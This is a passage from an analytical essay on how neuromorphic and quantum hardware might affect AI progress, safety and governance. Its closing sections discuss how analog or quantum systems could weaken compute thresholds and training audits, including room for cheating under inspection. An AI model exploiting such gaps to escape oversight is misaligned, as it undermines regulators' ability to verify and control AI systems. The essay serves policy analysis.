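Ivezic argues that with so few experts, two or three changed answers could move the averages enough to make headlines. An expert who moves from the 5–30% range to the 30–70% range raises the optimistic average of 26 people by about 1.5 points, so three such changes would explain less than 5 points of the latest 15-point rise. Many experts must have become more optimistic, or the pessimists must have left the panel. The survey's publishers can't easily separate these explanations. evolutionQ sells advice on quantum-safe security, so it gains if clients worry.

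*Quantum Horizon* (2026) found that expert surveys point to a code-breaking machine in the late 2030s, while models based on hardware trends point to the early 2050s. Weighting the two equally puts the median near 2046, a date that is unlikely under either method. Raising the surveys' weight from 25% to 75% increases the estimated chance of such a machine by 2035 from about 8% to 24%.

Hardware trends also don't account for improvements in algorithms. Ivezic notes that the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break a 2,048-bit key fell from 20 million in 2019 to under one million in May 2025, and to under 100,000 in a later design with aggressive assumptions. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that general AI might be five to ten years away. If he is right, general AI would arrive before large quantum computers or around the same time, even on the surveyed experts'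 timeline.

### Neuromorphic forecasts

Kudithipudi and colleagues cite a forecast that sales of neuromorphic chips would reach $556.6 million by 2026, and they expected systems of more than 10 billion neurons by the same year. The largest announced machine, at TU Dresden, has about 5 billion by its makers' count, so the size forecast looks too high by a factor of two.

The sales forecast is almost impossible to check because analysts do not agree on what to count. Grand View Research valued the neuromorphic market at about $5.3 billion in 2023, while MarketsandMarkets valued it at $28.5 million in 2024. The larger estimate is about 185 times the smaller, which suggests the firms count very different products. Starting from the smaller estimate, sales would have had to grow about twentyfold in two years to meet the forecast.

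### How much better hardware could change the pace

New hardware usually helps with only part of the work. If a share f of the work runs k times better, in speed or energy, and the rest stays the same, the overall gain is

gain = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about parallel machines in 1967. However large k becomes, the gain can't exceed 1/(1 − f).

Estimates by the research group Epoch AI help in choosing f. The group estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which about $2 billion went to running models for users. On these figures, a chip that only runs finished models would affect about 30% of the work. The share may be larger now, because much of today's training also consists of running a model to generate attempts at problems. Epoch AI also found that leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each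 year. The last column of the table converts each gain into years of ordinary progress at this rate.

| Case | f | k | Gain | Years of ordinary chip progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum speedup of a rare step | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 1.01 | 11 days |
| Chip that only serves users | 0.3 | 100 | 1.4 | 1 |
| NorthPole's measured lead over the L4, on nearly all work | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Tenfold better chip, on nearly all work | 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 | 5 |

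The last case would matter a great deal, but it assumes hardware that can train large models as well as run them, and no neuromorphic chip has done both. It also compares the new chip with today's GPUs. If the chip took five years to arrive, GPUs would be about 5.4 times better by then, so its tenfold lead would shrink to 1.9 times and the gain would be only 1.7 times.

Faster computing also speeds up research by less than the gain in computing speed. If researchers spend half their time waiting for computers and half on other work, computing that is 5.3 times faster would make their research 1.7 times faster. This estimate assumes that the mix of work stays fixed, but researchers might use the faster computing to run many more experiments.

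### Energy, chip supply and the GPU's head start

The argument that new hardware could be decisive starts with energy. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's total, and projected about 945 by 2030. If companies cannot get more power, a chip that does twice the work per watt doubles the amount of computing they can do. Kudithipudi and colleagues, most of whom work on neuromorphic systems, expect neuromorphic computing to have effects comparable to those of the AI revolution, although they say clear predictions are difficult.

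A second argument concerns chip supply. Only a handful of factories make the most advanced processors, and AI chips also need stacked memory that few companies produce. NorthPole uses an older 12-nanometre process and no external memory, so chips like it could be made in factories that GPU makers no longer compete for. But holding a large model entirely in on-chip memory takes hundreds of cards, so this approach would ease the current shortage but might create a new one at the older factories.

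Epoch AI examined these limits in 2024 and concluded that power and chip production were the tightest constraints on training. It still expected that by 2030 developers could train a model with about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 used. On that estimate, scarce power and chips would raise costs for several years before stopping growth in training computation.

The main argument against new hardware is that existing chips have far more money behind them and researchers are used to them. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $115 billion in the year to January 2025, roughly 200 times the neuromorphic sales forecast for 2026, and it has grown quickly since. This revenue pays for the next generation of chips and for software that most AI researchers already use. IBM's planned $10 billion for error-corrected quantum computers is large for the field but less than a tenth of Nvidia's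 data-centre revenue for that year.

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available machines. Her main example was neural networks, which succeeded only decades later, once GPUs were available. Her argument suggests that spiking networks may be better than they look, because researchers test them on GPUs, which make poor use of their sparsity. But it also suggests that the standstill Schuman described, in which chip makers and researchers wait for each other, will be hard to end.

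GPU makers can also adopt the most useful features of neuromorphic designs, such as low-precision numbers and larger on-chip memories. Quantum researchers compete with AI for attention. In the panel discussion published as *Future of Quantum Computing* (2025), a speaker who had spent two years on AI safety at OpenAI was optimistic about quantum computing but called AI "a giant that towers over everything else".

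### Quantum computers as a source of training data

In their July 2026 review, Tomašev and two colleagues say they suspect that the first real benefit of quantum computers to AI will be training data. A quantum computer would simulate molecules and materials that are hard to model or to measure in the laboratory, and an AI model on classical hardware would learn from the results. All three researchers work for Google, which has a stake in both quantum computing and AI.

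The data must be small enough to extract, because a full description of a quantum state would take an exponential number of measurements. Tomašev and colleagues point to a method called classical shadows:

1. The quantum computer prepares the state.
2. It measures each qubit along a direction chosen at random from X, Y and Z, and records the choices and the results.
3. It repeats this many times.
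4. To estimate a property of two particular qubits, a classical computer averages the runs in which both qubits happened to have the right directions, which is one run in nine.

A state of 50 qubits has 11,025 such two-qubit properties. About 900 runs give 100 usable results for each one, with a typical error of 0.1. Measuring each property separately to the same accuracy would take 1.1 million runs.

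Proofs show that such data can help classical models, which supports the general idea, although some problems, such as factoring, probably stay hard even with training data. The amount of data would be modest. In the earlier estimate of a useful learning task, each run on the superconducting machine took 0.45 seconds. At that speed, the 900 runs needed to describe one state would take about seven minutes, so the machine could describe about 78,000 states a year. By comparison, Open Molecules 2025, a dataset from Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, has over 100 million classical calculations.

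Quantum data would therefore have to be much more accurate than classical data, or cover cases where classical methods fail. Fast approximations fail for some molecules with strongly interacting electrons. But better classical methods have often caught up, and for the iron–sulfur cluster a single GPU server beat a quantum processor and all of Fugaku. Even if quantum data proved valuable, they would first improve models of chemistry and materials. Tomašev and colleagues speculate that the approach will eventually spread to other areas of AI, and that AI agents could use a quantum computer as a tool.

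### AI as a designer of hardware

AI is already improving ordinary chips. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its system AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and test programs, had made one matrix routine 23% faster, cutting the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. A 23% speedup saves only 1% overall if the routine takes up about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips.

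Google has also used AI to arrange the blocks on its chips since publishing a 2021 paper in *Nature*. Other chip-design researchers disputed the paper's comparison of the AI with human designers and existing software, so it remains uncertain how large an advance the AI was.

Quantum hardware may benefit more because its design is less mature. Besides decoders such as AlphaQubit 2, Tomašev and colleagues describe machine-learning systems that search for error-correcting codes requiring fewer physical qubits, choose how to connect the qubits, and design the pulses that control them. One system learns from the error checks and adjusts the pulses while the computer runs.

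Small improvements to the physical gates can greatly reduce the logical error rate or the number of qubits needed. The logical error rate of a distance-11 code scales with the sixth power of the physical error rate, so better pulses that halved the physical rate would divide the logical rate by 64. Engineers could instead use the improvement to shrink the code. With a threshold of 1% and a physical error rate of 0.1%, a distance-11 surface code uses 241 physical qubits per logical qubit. At half that physical rate, a distance-9 code would use 161 and have a lower logical error rate.

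AI could also look for applications in which a proven quantum speedup remains after all other overhead is counted. Tomašev and colleagues note that this search needs experts in both quantum algorithms and the application. A model with broad knowledge of both might find matches that people have missed. But AI can also reduce the advantage of quantum computers by finding better classical algorithms, as it did for 3SAT.

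Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought argued in 2025 that AI could speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs and more chip factories. They expect the software loop to start first because it needs no manufacturing. Hardware would probably lag because, under the share-of-work formula, the steps AI does not speed up limit the total gain. If a new chip takes 12 months to design and six to make and test, AI that designs ten times faster shortens the cycle from 18 months to 7.2, making it 2.5 times as fast. Even instant design would make the cycle only three times as fast unless manufacturing also sped up.

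Faster design would help GPUs too, so it would favour neuromorphic and quantum hardware only if their problems are mostly design problems. Quantum error correction is partly a design problem, but spiking chips also lack competitive models to run.

### Learning during use

Some researchers think new hardware could change what kind of AI people build as well as how soon, and their most common claim is about learning. Today's large models usually have fixed weights after training and adapt to a user only through the text in their input. Kudithipudi and colleagues list local learning among the advantages of neuromorphic systems. Shankar and colleagues want brain-inspired general AI to keep learning but count this among the unsolved problems.

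The evidence for low-energy learning comes from small tests, such as one in which a Loihi 2 chip learned to recognise 40 kinds of object. These tests don't show that general AI needs special hardware to keep learning. GPUs can also update a model's weights during use, but developers mostly avoid this because new training can damage old abilities and make a tested model unpredictable.

Memory is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because developers can store a small set of changes for each user instead of a separate copy of the model. A million copies of a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight would take up 70 petabytes. If each user's changes were a thousandth of the model's size, the changes for a million users would take up 70 terabytes, which fits on a few disks.

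Analog hardware would make a deeper difference. Each analog chip has its own irregularities, and a network that learns to use them can't simply be moved to another chip, so what it has learned is lost when the chip fails. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, called this mortal computation and thought it might be the only way to run a network of a trillion weights on a few watts. He tested a learning method suited to such chips only on small problems, where it did slightly worse than backpropagation.

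Hinton later stressed the disadvantage of giving up exact copies. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then combine their weight changes, so every copy benefits from all the data. Analog machines would have to pass on what they learned by example, as people do, which conveys much less information. If general AI depends on learning from vast amounts of data, this is a strong argument for digital machines.

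### Low-power robots

A second claim is that brain-like chips would let robots carry capable AI on board. A robot that depends on a data centre fails when it loses its connection. How much a low-power chip helps depends on what else uses the battery. Suppose a walking robot's motors draw 500 watts and its computer 100. A computer that used a hundredth of the power would cut the total from 600 watts to 501, so a two-hour battery would last about 24 minutes longer. If the robot stood still and its motors drew only 50 watts, the same change would make the battery last almost three times as long.

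The case is therefore stronger for machines that spend most of their time watching or listening. It also assumes that the chip does the job equally well, but Loihi 2 did worse in the Astrobee test. Shankar and colleagues list combining language with sensing and movement as an open problem. A robot could need that ability whether or not its chip used spikes.

### A quantum memory of everything a model has seen

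Tomašev and colleagues imagine pairing a language model with a quantum module that records all the information that ever passes through it, using fewer than 300 logical qubits. The number comes from the size of the quantum state, since 300 qubits have 2³⁰⁰ amplitudes, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The idea extends the proven memory advantage of quantum oracle sketching. The group acknowledges that the module's owner could make only certain kinds of queries, and only a limited number of them.

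These limits rule out most of what people mean by memory. Holevo's bound limits a measurement to 300 bits, and the measurement destroys the state. If the module held a billion tokens in equal superposition, a direct measurement would return one of them at random. The module could not look up what a user said last March. At best, it could answer a question about the whole record, such as which of two patterns fits it better, and only if the tokens had been recorded in a way that suited that question.

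Ordinary storage is also cheap. A service that handled a trillion tokens a day would produce about 1.5 petabytes of text a year at 4 bytes per token, which fits on about 50 large disks. A classical computer can search those disks as often as needed. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that memory is abundant on Earth and suggest spacecraft as a better use. A probe could carry a few qubits entangled with others on Earth, record data in them, and return the state by sending a few ordinary bits.

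The qubits would also have to run for long periods without a fault. If each of 300 logical qubits is checked for errors every 1.1 microseconds, that makes about 9 × 10¹⁵ checks in a year. For a 90% chance of a year without a fault, the error rate would have to be about one in 10¹⁷ per check. Google's Willow chip had 772 errors per million checks.

### Safety arguments about brain-like AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that faster hardware progress is probably bad for safety because it leaves less time to learn how to control advanced AI and lets developers succeed by brute force with methods they understand poorly. He was also wary of AI that copies parts of the brain, because developers might reproduce enough of the brain to get intelligence without understanding it or reproducing human motives. These arguments are based on reasoning about possible futures,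 not on experiments.

Bostrom was concerned with the AI's design, which need not involve a spiking chip. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes also focuses on design. Based on his reading of neuroscience, he argues that researchers may reach general AI by reproducing the brain's learning algorithms, and that the motives such a system acquires would depend on its built-in reward signals. He thinks a single powerful GPU could probably run these algorithms at human speed. If so, the danger could arise without neuromorphic hardware. Shankar and colleagues, who support brain-like AI, list ethical safeguards for autonomous neuromorphic systems as another open problem.

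### Limits on chips

Many proposals for governing AI rely on controlling computer chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that chips are a good point of control because large clusters are easy to detect, governments can count chips and deny access to them, and few companies make them. They base this argument on the present GPU supply chain. A successful chip made in older factories would make production less concentrated, and a low-power machine would be harder to find by its electricity use or heat.

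Measuring computing capacity would also become harder. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, proposed a treaty in 2025 that would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 GPUs. Hala Point equals about a fifth of an H100 if inspectors count only the operations its chips perform, and ten H100s if they use Intel's headline figure, which includes skipped operations.

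The European Union's AI Act has a similar difficulty. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A sparse network that reached the same ability with a tenth of the operations could fall below that threshold, and so could a quantum computation, because quantum gates are not floating-point operations. GPUs also allow sparse and low-precision training, so regulators will face this even if neuromorphic chips stay rare. Testing what a model can do, instead of counting operations, would avoid the problem.

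Governments already restrict quantum computers, mainly for security reasons. Under US export rules issued in September 2024, a machine with 34 to 99 qubits needs a licence only if its two-qubit gates fail at most once in 10,000 operations. From 100 qubits, the limit is one failure in 1,000. Quantinuum's Helios has 98 qubits and 0.8 errors per 1,000 operations, so under these rules it would need a licence if it had two more qubits at the same error rate.

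### Inspecting analog and quantum systems

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check how a company has trained a model. The company's chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights. The company would give inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would re-run parts of it to see whether the results matched. This works because digital chips can repeat a calculation almost exactly.

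Digital neuromorphic chips could fit such a scheme because their weights are ordinary numbers, although a chip that learns during use would need frequent snapshots. Analog chips fit badly because their noise and drift would force inspectors to accept approximate matches, which would leave room for cheating. Noise and drift would also hinder researchers who study how models work, because they need to read and change internal values precisely. However, weights that work on only one chip are harder to steal.

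A quantum computer limits inspection in a more basic way, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measurement disturbs it. Inspectors can still keep the classical list of gates, re-run the circuit and measure something different each time. Urmila Mahadev proved in 2018 that an ordinary computer can check that a quantum computer did a requested calculation, assuming that a certain cryptographic problem is hard for quantum computers. That check does not explain what a model has learned.

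Re-running a circuit requires the original input. If a quantum memory had taken in a stream of data that nobody kept, there would be only one copy of the resulting state, and an audit would use it up.
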